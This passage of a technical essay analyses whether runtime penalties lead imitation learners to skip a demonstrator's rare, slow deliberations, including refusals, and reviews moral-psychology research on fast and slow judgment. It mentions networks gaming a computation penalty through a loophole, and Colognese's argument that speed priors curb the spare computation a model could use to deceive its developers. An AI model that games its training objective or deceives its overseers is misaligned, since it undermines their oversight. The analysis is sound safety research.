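Graves also found that the networks' behavior was quite sensitive to the size of the time penalty, and that there was no obvious way to choose it. The formula suggests a reason for the sensitivity. When problems all need about the same amount of computation, the comparison between k(C − 1) and d comes out the same way for all of them, so a small change in the penalty can make the network skip the whole class at once.

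On text from Wikipedia, the networks used more computation where the next character was hard to predict, such as at spaces between words. This made little difference to their accuracy, but it shows that a network can learn to use more computation on some inputs than on others, which is an assumption behind the formula.

A developer also has to measure the computation correctly. In one variant, Graves penalized the expected number of repetitions instead of the actual number. The networks learned to assign a high probability to stopping after the first step, then continue anyway and make the later outputs large enough to dominate the answer. This let them do the extra computation with little penalty. An imitator with a similar loophole could keep deliberating at almost any k.

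The delay seen under S_Kt returns if the objective includes a one-time penalty for program length as well as a penalty of k bits per second of runtime. Each hard case then offsets only d − k(C − 1) bits of the length penalty. At k = 0.0001 that is 0.109 bits, so a deliberating program 1,000 bits longer than the shortcut needs about 9,200 hard cases instead of 2,133. Enough data can offset the extra length as long as the runtime penalty leaves some gain on each case.

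### Paying for the longest case every time

The frequency cancelled because the predictor's runtime included deliberation on only 100 requests. An ordinary neural network without early stopping performs the same calculations on every input. If it is large enough to carry out an hour of reasoning on a hard case, it also takes an hour on each request for a parking permit. Processing the office's million requests would take an extra 3.6 billion seconds of computing, or about 114 years, to save the same 47 bits.

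Deliberation now adds k(C − 1) bits to every prediction but still saves only e × d on average. Selection drops it when

k(C − 1) > e × d

The break-even penalty rate is about 0.000000013 bits per second, ten thousand times lower than before. Suppose the rate is k = 0.00001 bits per second. If the penalty is based on average time, an hour of reasoning adds a penalty of 0.036 bits but saves 0.469 bits, so the predictor keeps it. If the penalty is based on the longest case, the predictor keeps it only if hard cases make up more than 7.7% of requests.

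Premise (2) is fully true for this form of penalty. Making hard cases ten times rarer has the same effect as making their runtime ten times as long.

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) describes both kinds of penalty for neural networks. The "max speed prior" favors the program with the least computation available for any one input. A developer could approximate it by training a small network and moving to a slightly larger one only if the small one performs badly. The "average-case speed prior" favors the program that uses the least computation on average. A developer could approximate it by penalizing repeated computation, or by attaching an output to every layer so that the network can answer early.

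Colognese prefers the average because he wants the penalty to discourage programs that use computation to deceive their developers, a concern unrelated to rare decisions. A penalty on the maximum leaves such a program plenty of spare computation on easy inputs, where the honest work takes only a fraction of what is available. At the office, a network big enough for the hard cases would have nearly an hour to spare on each of the other 999,900 requests. The average penalty removes that spare computation. It also suits the imitator, because it adds a penalty for deliberation only when the predictor deliberates.

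He also sketches a search that behaves differently from either formula. It starts with a tiny allowance of average computation and raises it slowly until some program performs well enough. Suppose "well enough" means agreeing with the demonstrator on 99.99% of requests. The shortcut that always takes the likeliest action agrees on 99.999%, so the search would stop before reaching a program that deliberates. Rarity is decisive even though the search counts average time, because a shortcut passes if its errors are rare enough to fit within the tolerance, and any saving in computation is then enough to select it. Colognese says that the search could go on to stricter standards, but in the office example only a standard above 99.999% would exclude the shortcut.

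More data can help if the developer penalizes the longest case only once, through a prior. It can't change the result under the formula above, which applies the penalty at every prediction, so both sides grow together. Hubinger notes that circuit size can serve as a prior without a separate term for simplicity, since the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. If following the demonstrator's reasoning took 3,599 extra gates at one bit each, 7,674 hard cases would be enough to outweigh that penalty, after about 77 million requests. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) uses a one-time penalty for memory. Its prior penalizes a model of the world according to a limit on the space the model may use within an episode, so a single episode that needs a great deal of memory raises the penalty as much as if every episode did.

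Circuit depth is a special case because gates that run in parallel don't add to it. An hour of reasoning spent checking thousands of precedents doesn't need a deep circuit, so the penalty may be slight. But if each thought depends on the one before, the penalty applies to the whole chain.

### The cost of noticing

With a fixed penalty per second, the rarity of a decision doesn't affect whether a predictor skips the deliberation, but only if the predictor can identify when to deliberate without extra runtime. It can in the office example, where a quick look shows which 100 requests are hard. Elsewhere, hard cases may look like ordinary ones until somebody checks.

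Let the noticing cost be s seconds on every request. Over many requests, checking and then deliberating adds k × s + k × e(C − 1) bits per request and saves e × d. The predictor stops checking when

e < k × s / (d − k(C − 1))

With k = 0.00001 and s = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.000001/0.433, or about 2.3 hard cases per million requests. Below that frequency, the penalty for running the checks exceeds the benefit from catching the hard cases, so the predictor never identifies which requests needed an hour of deliberation.

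The office has 100 hard cases per million requests, well above the limit. Over a million requests, checking would add a penalty of 1 bit and reasoning 3.6 bits, while deliberation would save 46.9 bits. If the runtime penalty rises to k = 0.0001, the limit rises to about 92 per million. Checking and reasoning then add 46 bits, so deliberation is still favored, but by less than one bit. A runtime penalty that seems harmless to deliberation when noticing hard cases takes no time can come very close to eliminating it when noticing takes a tenth of a second.

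These figures assume that a predictor loses only 0.469 bits per hard case when it doesn't check. If it can't distinguish hard cases from ordinary ones without checking, it will probably lose more. For example, if the demonstrator grants every ordinary request, the 10 refusals all come from hard cases, but the predictor can't see which requests those are. A calibrated predictor then gives each of the million requests a 0.001% chance of refusal. It loses about 180 bits in total, or 1.8 per hard case. This larger loss makes checking more worthwhile, so at k = 0.00001 the limit falls from 2.3 hard cases per million to about 0.4. Log loss therefore gives hidden hard cases some protection from being skipped, because the predictor loses many bits on each refusal to which it gave a very low probability.

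Noticing a hard case may also take little computation. In Graves's networks, one extra unit determined after every repetition whether to continue, which is a tiny addition to a network of any size. A crude check for a few alarming words would take little computation too. But some cases look hard only to someone who has already thought about them, and noticing those could account for most of C.

Under S_Kt, the time spent noticing hard cases hardly matters. Spending a tenth of a second on it per request raises the one-time penalty from 0.44 to 0.55 bits, which two hard cases are enough to offset.

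Hubinger's simulator of bouncing spheres is mainly an example of the time spent noticing a rare case. Once a program knows that two spheres have met, it can quickly work out how they bounce, whether they started as neighbors or at opposite ends of the cube. Looking for collisions takes much longer. With 1,000 spheres, there are 499,500 pairs to check at every step. If each sphere has 10 close neighbors, a program that checks only neighbors has 5,000 pairs to check, about a hundredth as many. The general program makes the other 494,500 checks at every step, even when no distant spheres meet. If distant collisions are rare enough, a speed prior that counts average time will therefore favor the program that skips those checks.

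Under a fixed penalty per second, varied training would produce the general rule only if it included a larger share of steps with distant collisions. A longer recording of the same spheres, still mostly meeting their neighbors, would keep the frequency of distant collisions below the limit and so would not help, though it would be enough under S_Kt.

### A guarantee for the whole history

The calculations so far compare one deliberating predictor with one shortcut. Filan and colleagues prove something broader about S_Kt, which they call Theorem 9. It compares predictions based on S_Kt with those of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. Suppose each prediction receives a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, and the ideal predictor expects a total loss of L over n predictions. The S_Kt predictor then expects a total of at most

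L + 2D_n + 2√(L × D_n)

where D_n grows no faster than a constant times log n. D_n measures the expected total excess log loss of S_Kt. If the ideal predictor never errs, L is zero and the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically. If the ideal predictor errs at a steady rate, the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n), which becomes negligible per prediction as n grows.

The theorem requires that some program can compute the true probability of any history, to within a constant factor, in time polynomial in the history's length. The logarithm comes from this condition. If the program needs n³ steps for a history of length n, S_Kt adds a runtime penalty of log2(n³) = 3 × log2 n bits, which is about 60 bits when n is a million. The rest of the penalty is the program's length, which doesn't grow with n.

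A person plausibly meets the condition if her thinking time per decision has a limit. If the demonstrator never spends more than a day on one request, and her brain has finitely many possible states, a computer can work through every state she might be in, and every way her thoughts might go, in a fixed number of steps per decision. That number would be enormous, but it wouldn't grow with the number of requests, so the total time for n requests would be proportional to n. Even if she reread her whole file before each decision, the total would grow only about as fast as n². She would fail the condition if each decision took her twice as long as the one before.

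Theorem 9 supports the earlier calculation. An hour of thought is a constant factor, and S_Kt eventually learns a demonstrator who sometimes thinks for an hour. For S_Fast, the same proof gives a bound that includes the entropy of the history, which can grow in proportion to n when chance is involved.

But the theorem limits only the total excess loss, and a small total can still include errors on every hard case. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the simplest version of such a limit, for Solomonoff's mixture. The mixture gives any history at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that a program of length ℓ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total excess log loss relative to that program is at most ℓ bits. S_Kt has a similar limit, with an added term for running time.

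*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that a limit on the total loss can be broken down into errors on single steps. If the total excess loss is at most B bits, the average over n requests is at most B/n. This limits the expected loss on a request picked at random, which is almost never a hard case. The whole loss could fall on hard cases, so their average is only known to be at most B/(e × n), which at the office is ten thousand times larger. With B = 1,000 bits and a million requests, the limit is 0.001 bits per request and 10 bits per hard case. The shortcut loses only 0.469 bits per hard case, so the limit doesn't rule it out until after about 21 million requests.

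A thousand bits is far too few to describe a person. Filan and colleagues say that the constants in their bounds depend on the source of the data. If the relevant part of the demonstrator's mind took a billion bits to describe, about 125 megabytes, a limit of that size would permit the shortcut for some 21 trillion requests, or 21 million years in an office that handles a million requests a year.

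#### Errors on the decisions alone

The history also contains the requests, so the data come from the demonstrator and her public together. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, examine this problem for Solomonoff's mixture. Their example is a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from color films. The rule is simple, but a realistic description of which films people make would be enormous, and the usual limit on total error is small only if the films and the rule together are simple. Likewise, the demonstrator might follow a short rule even though her public is very complicated.

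They show that the mixture can still learn such a rule. The mixture's error on a decision is the probability it gives to the wrong answer. If a k-bit program computes the rule within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors over all decisions is at most of order k³ log⁴ k, however complicated the inputs are.

The sum of the unsquared errors has no such limit. For infinitely many values of N, some list of N inputs makes this sum at least of order log N/(log log N)², even if the right answer is always the same. As a simple illustration of the difference, if the error on the mth case is 1/m, the squared errors never add up to more than 1.65, while the errors themselves add up to 5.2 after a hundred cases and 14.4 after a million, and their sum grows without limit.

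For an imitator that samples its actions, the plain sum is the relevant one because it equals the expected number of wrong acts. So a bounded sum of squares means that errors become rare, but not that they stop.

The proven error bounds are weaker when only some decisions follow a rule, as when the demonstrator's hard cases obey a strict principle and the rest of her behavior is haphazard. The bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove for such patterns grows exponentially with the length of the rule. For a rule of 50 bits, the bound on the squared errors contains a factor of 2^100, which makes it too large to be useful in practice. They don't know whether a much better bound exists. They mention a variant of the mixture that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels. For a computable labeling rule, this variant keeps even the plain sum of the errors bounded. That suggests building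 an imitator to predict only the demonstrator's decisions, not the requests that prompt them. However, all these results concern Solomonoff's mixture, not S_Kt.

#### The ideal predictor and a usable one

S_Kt also differs from any imitator that somebody could run. Filan and colleagues show how to compute S_Kt to any desired accuracy, but their method takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time method can do it. For the proof, they consider a demonstrator who computes the predictor's forecast and then does whatever the forecast rates as less likely. If the predictor runs in polynomial time, so does this demonstrator. Theorem 9 would then limit the predictor to logarithmically many mistakes, yet it is wrong every time.

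By the same reasoning, no fast predictor can match Theorem 9's guarantee for every demonstrator fast enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. A person at an office is unlikely to be so contrary, but the theorem still doesn't simply carry over to a runtime-penalized imitator, because the imitator is supposed to be fast.

Cryptography adds another obstacle. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), the probabilities of a time-bounded universal prior can, roughly speaking, be computed efficiently only if one-way functions don't exist. Much of cryptography depends on these functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The paper's approach avoids the obstacle by drawing approximate samples from the prior instead of computing its probabilities.

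#### Forecasts and acts

Theorem 9 scores forecasts of a history that the demonstrator produces, so it doesn't account for an imitator's mistakes leading to more mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a result by Ross and Bagnell that bounds this effect for tasks that restart after T decisions. If a predictor errs at a rate of ε in situations the demonstrator would meet, the upper bound on the imitator's mistakes is proportional to T²ε instead of Tε. The shortcut that picks the most likely action has an error rate of one in 100,000, so over 1,000 decisions Tε is 0.01 and T²ε is 10.

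Cohen and colleagues prove the kind of guarantee that rare decisions would need. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, they can limit its probability with the imitator in charge. The guarantee depends on the demonstrator's help as well as on prediction, because the imitator asks her to act when its leading models disagree. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models the imitator considers. One set of models they suggest consists of all policies that a program can compute in linear time. This limit doesn't reduce the weight of slower policies within it, but it excludes any policy that exceeds it, so the guarantee would lapse for a demonstrator whose thinking takes too long.

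The table shows when each penalty makes selection drop deliberation, where m is the number of hard cases in the history and k is the penalty per unit of computation.

| Penalty | Selection drops deliberation when | Does rarity matter? | Does cost matter? | Does more data cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of total time, as in S_Kt | m × d < Δℓ + log2(1 + e(C − 1)) | Only as a delay | Very little | Yes |
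| Fixed price on average time | k(C − 1) > d | No | Yes | No |
| The same, with a noticing cost s | k(C − 1) + k × s/e > d | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest case, charged at every prediction | k(C − 1) > e × d | Yes, fully | Yes | No |
| Longest case or circuit size, charged once | k(C − 1) > m × d | Only as a delay | Yes | Yes |
| Fastest program that performs well enough | The shortcut's errors fit the tolerance | Yes, fully | Any saving is enough | No |

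## Whether refusals and careful moral judgments are expensive to predict

The office example depends on two assumptions: an hour of the demonstrator's thought takes the predictor an hour of computing, and nobody can guess the outcome from a quick look at the request. Under premise (3), the same is true of real refusals and careful moral judgments. It is true of some, but many refusals seem to take little computing to predict, including some that people feel very strongly about.

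### Slow for the person, costly for the predictor

The time a person takes over a decision can overstate or understate the computation a predictor would need, as in these four decisions at the office.

| | Cheap to predict | Costly to predict |
|---|---|---|
| She decides at once | She renews a parking permit that is in order | She glances at a signature and sees that somebody forged it |
| She takes an hour | She reads a long appeal against a fee that she has no power to waive, then refuses | She works out whether a chemist's order fits the research he describes, and one line of it decides the matter |

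A person who has looked at signatures for twenty years might refuse a forged one in half a second without being able to explain how she recognized it. To predict her refusal, an imitator would need a model of handwriting about as good as hers. An imitator penalized for runtime could therefore fail to reproduce refusals like this, even though she never deliberates over them.

She spends the hour on the fee appeal out of courtesy and always refuses it. A predictor that skips the hour and predicts a refusal is always right, so d, the log loss that a shortcut adds per hard case, is zero.

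A decision that takes a person a long time can also take little time to predict, because a computer can do the same reasoning faster. A computer can check in far less than a second whether an accountant's two columns of figures balance. If a predictor could follow the demonstrator's reasoning in 36 seconds instead of an hour, it would keep doing so under a runtime penalty per second about a hundred times higher.

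Only the chemist's order fits the argument well. Her verdict depends on details that she finds by thinking, and a predictor has no quicker way to find them. Even then, the imitator misses her refusals only if she usually grants requests that look like this one. It could miss the office's 10 refusals because she grants 90 similar requests. If she refused 90 and granted 10, an imitator that always took the most likely action would refuse all 100, wrongly refusing the 10 she would have granted.

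### Refusals that come at once

People often refuse without deliberating, and they think worse of someone who deliberates over a choice they believe should be obvious. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied this using taboo trade-offs, which set a value that a community holds sacred, such as a life, against money. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another.

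The researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages a hospital. In the taboo versions, Robert could spend $1,000,000 to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or keep the money for equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. Each version said what Robert decided and whether he had decided quickly and easily or only after much time and thought. Readers rated Robert and his decision, and the researchers combined some of the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

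| | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo trade-off, average outrage | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic trade-off, average outrage | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Saving Johnny didn't fully excuse Robert's hesitation. When the alternative was money, Robert was judged more harshly if he saved the boy after long thought (3.43) than if he saved him at once (1.51).

This experiment measured how people judge hesitation and didn't time anyone's refusals. It suggests that a person might keep certain refusals ready because observers lose respect for someone who stops to weigh a child's life against equipment.

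*Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012) reports that people quickly rejected plans that required harming someone intentionally and by personal force, but took longer when a plan involved neither intentional harm nor personal force. The paper offers two explanations for its results: people under time pressure may simply say no, or they may use moral principles as quick rules. A predictor could copy either habit with little computation.

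*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a reanalysis that supports the same conclusion. In an influential early experiment, participants took longer to approve of harming someone in person than to disapprove of it. The difference came from a small set of dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved, and the predicted pattern disappeared once researchers removed those dilemmas. The quick refusals therefore seem to have come mostly from dilemmas where nearly everyone disapproved. A calibrated predictor that gives refusal a 95% probability in such a case loses only about 0.29 bits on average, without following any reasoning.

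People don't all have the same rules. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about buying and selling various things. Trade in votes, body parts and adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists, but hardly bothered libertarians. An imitator therefore has to encode its demonstrator's particular rules. This makes the program longer, but it stores the rules once and can apply them quickly.

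A runtime penalty therefore does little to favor imitators that drop refusals of this sort. If the demonstrator would never sell a client's address at any price, the fastest accurate prediction is that she refuses.

### What reflection changes

Most experiments on slow moral judgment use dilemmas in which harming or killing one person would save several others. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice the utilitarian answer and refusing it the deontological answer. According to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, refusal comes from a fast emotional reaction, while acceptance comes from slower reasoning that competes with it. If the theory is right, premise (3) is backwards for these cases. Refusals would take little computation to imitate, and an imitator that tried to use less computation would refuse too often.

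*Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory on 82 undergraduates. One of the dilemmas asks whether to kill a crying baby to save a large number of townspeople. Under cognitive load, participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second and didn't slow refusals. But it didn't change how often people gave either answer, so Quinlan and Cohen count the result as only partial support for the theory.

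In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög and colleagues tested whether time pressure or cognitive load changes people's answers to moral dilemmas. They had 543 people answer under time pressure and 559 after a delay. The first group gave utilitarian answers in 48.6% of dilemmas and the second in 45.3%, not a significant difference. Cognitive load made no significant difference either, in a comparison between groups of 143 and 168 people.

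Later studies disagree even about whether deliberation makes people more or less likely to refuse. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 119 Japanese female university students the standard trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless somebody diverts it toward one. Utilitarian answers, which favor diverting it, fell from 52.9% on intuition to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion, so in this case reflection produced more refusals. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. By contrast, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, link reasoning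 to accepting the utilitarian choice.

A meta-analysis that Quinlan and Cohen cite found no convincing evidence that people refuse quickly and that slower reasoning sometimes overrides the refusal. Even *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), which defends the theory that there are two distinct processes, grants that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. So we can infer little from a refusal about how much thought it took.

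#### Asking twice

For an imitator, it matters more how often reflection changes an answer that was already available. In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys ran four studies in which people answered each dilemma twice. The first answer had to come under time pressure, with a second task to keep them from deliberating. They could then take as long as they liked over the final one. These are the approximate shares that Quinlan and Cohen report, with the missing 5% filled in by subtraction:

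| First answer | Finally accepts the sacrifice | Finally refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 74% | 5% |
| Refuses | 11% | 10% |

In about 87% of the final acceptances, the first answer was also to accept, so people usually didn't need to reflect in order to accept. They may have repeated their first answer just to look consistent, but that seems unlikely to explain much, because the acceptance rate was similar in a pretest that asked only once (85.4%, against 84.5% of the final answers in the main studies).

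The first and final answers agreed 84% of the time, but a predictor could not safely ignore the reflection, because slightly more than half of the initial refusals became acceptances. A calibrated predictor given only the overall acceptance rate would lose about 0.61 bits per final answer. If it were also given each first answer, it would still lose about 0.48 bits, close to what the shortcut loses per hard case at the office.

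Modeling a person's reflection could save at most those 0.48 bits on average, and probably saves less. Some people may change their minds for no predictable reason, and a predictor that knew the person and the dilemma would start with better odds. Still, these snap refusals were much less settled than the near-unanimous ones, so a fast rule that copied the snap refusals would often be wrong about what the person decides after thinking.

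#### When slow answers are hard to predict

*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* gives some reason to expect slowness and unpredictability to go together. The Rasch model comes from ability testing. Here it gives each person a number a, for the tendency to accept sacrifices, and each dilemma a number b, for how difficult it is to accept. In the model's standard form,

probability of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

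When a and b are equal, the probability is 50%. Across five data sets, people answered most slowly when the two numbers matched. A predictor that uses little compute and knows only a and b therefore has its highest loss, close to a full bit, on the decisions that take people longest. When the numbers are far apart, people answer quickly and the predictor does well.

This would also explain why some refusals are slow. Quinlan and Cohen describe two studies in which the slowest answers were refusals to act in impersonal dilemmas, such as the one in which pulling a lever diverts the train. People are relatively willing to act in such dilemmas, so the refusals were probably less common, like the 10 refusals at the office.

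The model only partly supports premise (3), because more computation may not make an unpredictable answer easier to predict. As Quinlan and Cohen point out, an even split between yes and no could come from people answering at random. If a passing mood settles the close cases, a predictor that follows the whole deliberation incurs nearly as much loss as the shortcut. None of these experiments distinguishes random answers from answers that more computation would predict. Doing so would require recording people's reasoning and testing how much better the record predicts their final answers than the dilemma and their past answers do.

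The experiments also concern decisions that take seconds, so they provide very little evidence about an hour of thought at an office. Responses to imagined dilemmas also don't always predict conduct. In an experiment discussed by Quinlan and Cohen, participants believed that five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless they pressed a button to divert it to one mouse. When the dilemma was presented on paper, 34% chose to do nothing, compared with 16% in front of the cages. Gautheron, Quinton and Smeding (2024), in *Conflict in moral and nonmoral decision making*, caution that dilemmas with this much conflict may not represent moral decisions in general.

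### Where a rule doesn't settle the matter

Suppose the demonstrator has a rule against giving out clients' addresses and nearly always applies it at once. If an ambulance crew needs to find a client who has collapsed, she has to decide whether to suspend the rule. If a stranger asks which bus a client takes home, she has to decide whether the rule covers bus routes. If a teacher asks for an address because he thinks a child there is in danger, she has to weigh the client's privacy against the child's safety.

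An imitator that has learned only the rule will refuse the ambulance crew and may tell the stranger about the bus. So the shortcut can lead to too many refusals in some cases and too few in others, even when the rule is intact.

Predicting her answer in such cases may require a lot of computation. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes decide whether they may break a rule by "virtual bargaining", or simulating a negotiation among the people involved. If the demonstrator does this, a predictor has to work out what she thinks the client and the crew would each accept, and where she thinks they would agree. Each additional person adds to the computation. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins to turn such bargaining into a probabilistic model, which might eventually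 give predictors a faster way to compute her answer.

Rewording a request can also change whether people apply a rule to it. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who are outraged by taboo trade-offs often go along with them once somebody presents them as routine or tragic. Robert's choice between Johnny and the money would look different if the money were for equipment that saves other children. A predictor that matches requests to rules by a few key words could miss this reframing, or change its prediction in response to one that the demonstrator would see through.

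In an experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon, which Quinlan and Cohen also review, a demanding memory task made people less willing to kill one person to save five. It had no such effect when the sacrifice would save 500. If a person stops refusing at some number between five and 500, a predictor can handle cases far from that number quickly and needs the details only for cases near it.

How well a predictor reproduces exceptions under a runtime penalty depends heavily on whether it can spot them. Suppose the office receives 1,000 requests for addresses, and the demonstrator grants 5 of them, each after an hour's thought. If the predictor can't tell which requests she deliberated over, a calibrated shortcut gives each a 0.5% chance of success and loses about 45 bits in total. To avoid that loss, the predictor would have to reason for an hour about each of the 1,000 requests, which is worthwhile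 only if the penalty is below about 0.000013 bits per second. That is a tenth of the break-even penalty for the original 100 hard cases.

But she refused most of the requests at once, so she must have had a quick way to tell which ones needed thought. Suppose she paused over 20 and granted 5 of those, and that the predictor can recognize the 20 just as quickly. It then has to follow only 20 hours of reasoning to save about 16 bits, which is worthwhile if the runtime penalty is below about 0.00023 bits per second. An imitator that copies the demonstrator's hesitation is therefore much more likely to also copy the exceptions she makes after thinking.

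### People who ration their own thinking

A person can't deliberate over every request either. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that the best moral judgments are those that rational bargainers would agree on. Negotiating everything would take far too much time and effort, so on this account people use rules, estimates of consequences and imagined agreements to approximate the result. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and computing power.

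This supports premise (3) less than it first seems to. A demonstrator who economizes sensibly might deliberate for an hour because her own shortcuts leave her with no idea what to decide, and a predictor's shortcuts will probably do badly on those decisions too. But she might also deliberate when she is almost sure, because being wrong would be terrible, and a predictor's shortcuts might still work there.

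A runtime penalty affects these two reasons very differently. In the following invented example, harm is measured in hours of her time, so she thinks for an hour whenever doing so avoids more than an hour's worth of harm on average.

| | Disputed parking permit | Sale of a poison |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong decision | 3 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Chance that an hour's thought corrects her first decision | 50% | 1% |
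| Average harm avoided by thinking | 1.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Log loss avoided by predicting her thought | 1 bit | 0.081 bits |
| Highest price at which the predictor follows it | 0.00028 bits per second | 0.000022 bits per second |

She deliberates in both cases, and deliberating does more good in the poison case. With a runtime penalty of 0.0001 bits per second, the imitator reproduces her reasoning about the permit but skips her reasoning about the poison. She thinks about the poison because the stakes are high, but log loss doesn't measure stakes. Her reasoning is unlikely to change her mind, so simulating it improves the imitator's predictions too little to offset the penalty.

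The shortcut for the poison is still right 99% of the time. If her first decision is nearly always to refuse, the imitator reproduces nearly all her refusals but misses the rare exceptions. The shortcut is dangerous when she would nearly always approve the sale and spends the hour checking for the one buyer in a hundred she shouldn't trust.

People may not ration their thinking this neatly. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory, argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process a person uses. It points to people's preferences among kinds of judgment and to the persistence of "model-free" decisions, which people base on past rewards without working out the consequences. Concern for reputation could also affect how long people deliberate. Readers of Robert's story thought better of him for agonizing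 over two sick boys, so a person might take an hour over a tragic choice even if she had made up her mind in the first minute. An imitator could then predict her choice without simulating the rest of the hour.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) recommends that AI systems save computation in a similar way when their decisions affect people with conflicting goals. Such a system would approximate the agreement those people would reach, using methods that need less computation where a moral standard deems them good enough. A penalized imitator's choice of method depends only on log loss and the runtime penalty.

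### Brains that are already biased toward speed

Hubinger's argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior* counts against premise (3). Compared with a computer, a brain has a huge amount of memory close at hand but performs sequential steps very slowly. It can therefore store information easily but struggles with long chains of computation. If the brain's structure acts as a prior over what it can learn, that prior strongly favors fast procedures. Fast procedures also tend to use less energy, so evolution would favor them for that reason too. Hubinger suggests that a speed prior might therefore model people well, even if it models physics badly, because the laws of physics are short but take enormous computation to simulate.

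Refusals and moral judgments that follow from standing rules or habits seem to take little computation to predict. A person who has to act in a second or two can't run a long chain of reasoning, so a short one produces the behavior.

The argument is weaker for instant recognition. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so half a second allows perhaps one or two hundred steps in sequence, but millions of neurons can take part in each step. A penalty on circuit depth, which counts only the longest chain of steps, would hardly affect a predictor that copied this process, while a penalty on total computation could affect it a great deal. The penalty for predicting a person's reaction to the forged signature therefore depends on which measure the developer chooses.

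Storage raises a similar difficulty. A brain can store thousands of particular rules and memories using few resources, but S_Kt adds one bit of penalty for every bit of program. Hubinger also mentions the "random hard-coded bits that produce human values", which a predictor of human choices would have to learn from data or contain from the start. A penalty on runtime alone matches the brain's constraints better than one that also penalizes program length.

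Neither version helps much with the chemist's order. When the demonstrator thinks for an hour, she takes thousands of quick steps, remembering the results and using each one to choose the next step. A prior that favors speed may make each step easy to model, but the predictor still has to run the whole chain unless it can find a shorter way to compute her answer.

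## Whether the skipped decisions are the ones that matter most

Neither log loss nor the runtime penalty depends on how much is at stake in a decision. The imitator's errors will therefore concentrate on high-stakes decisions only if predicting those decisions well also tends to take a lot of computation for each bit of log loss it saves.

Suppose the office receives 100 requests that take the demonstrator six minutes each, in addition to its 100 hour-long cases. She refuses 10 of the short requests as well, and a shortcut again loses 0.469 bits per case. At a runtime penalty of 0.0002 bits per second, following six minutes of reasoning adds a penalty of 0.07 bits, and following an hour adds 0.72, so selection keeps the short deliberations and drops the long ones. An imitator that samples its actions then makes about 18 wrong decisions, all in the hour-long cases. The table measures harm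 in hours of the demonstrator's time.

| Which requests are dangerous | Average harm per error in an hour-long case | Total harm from 18 errors |
|---|---|---|
| The hour-long ones | 100 hours | 1,800 hours |
| Half of each kind | 50.5 hours | 909 hours |
| The six-minute ones | 1 hour | 18 hours |

The imitator, its log loss and its number of errors are the same in all three rows. Premise (4) amounts to the claim that real decisions resemble the first row.

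### Thinking longer when more is at risk

People take longer to decide when more is at risk. Someone who spends a few seconds choosing a sandwich may spend a week reading the contract for a house. Organizations also deliberately slow down dangerous decisions with second signatures, ethics committees and waiting periods. All of this adds to the reasoning a predictor would have to follow.

High stakes can also reduce what a predictor gains by following the reasoning, as they did with the sale of the poison. Suppose the demonstrator thinks for an hour only when this avoids at least an hour's worth of harm on average. If a decision puts 3 hours' worth of harm at stake, she thinks about it only when she has at least a one-in-three chance of correcting her first answer. With 1,000 hours at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. The table gives the borderline case at each level of harm, assuming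 that her thinking settles the matter.

| Harm of a wrong decision | Smallest chance of a correction that justifies an hour | Log loss avoided by following the hour | Highest penalty at which the predictor follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 33% | 0.918 bits | 0.00026 bits per second |
| 10 hours | 10% | 0.469 bits | 0.00013 bits per second |
| 100 hours | 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.000022 bits per second |
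| 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.0000032 bits per second |

This is the best reason to believe premise (4), because it doesn't assume that slow decisions happen to be the important ones. But it applies only where the demonstrator is almost sure of the answer. When she is unsure about a dangerous request, the predictor gains as much from following her deliberation as it would if she were equally unsure about a parking permit.

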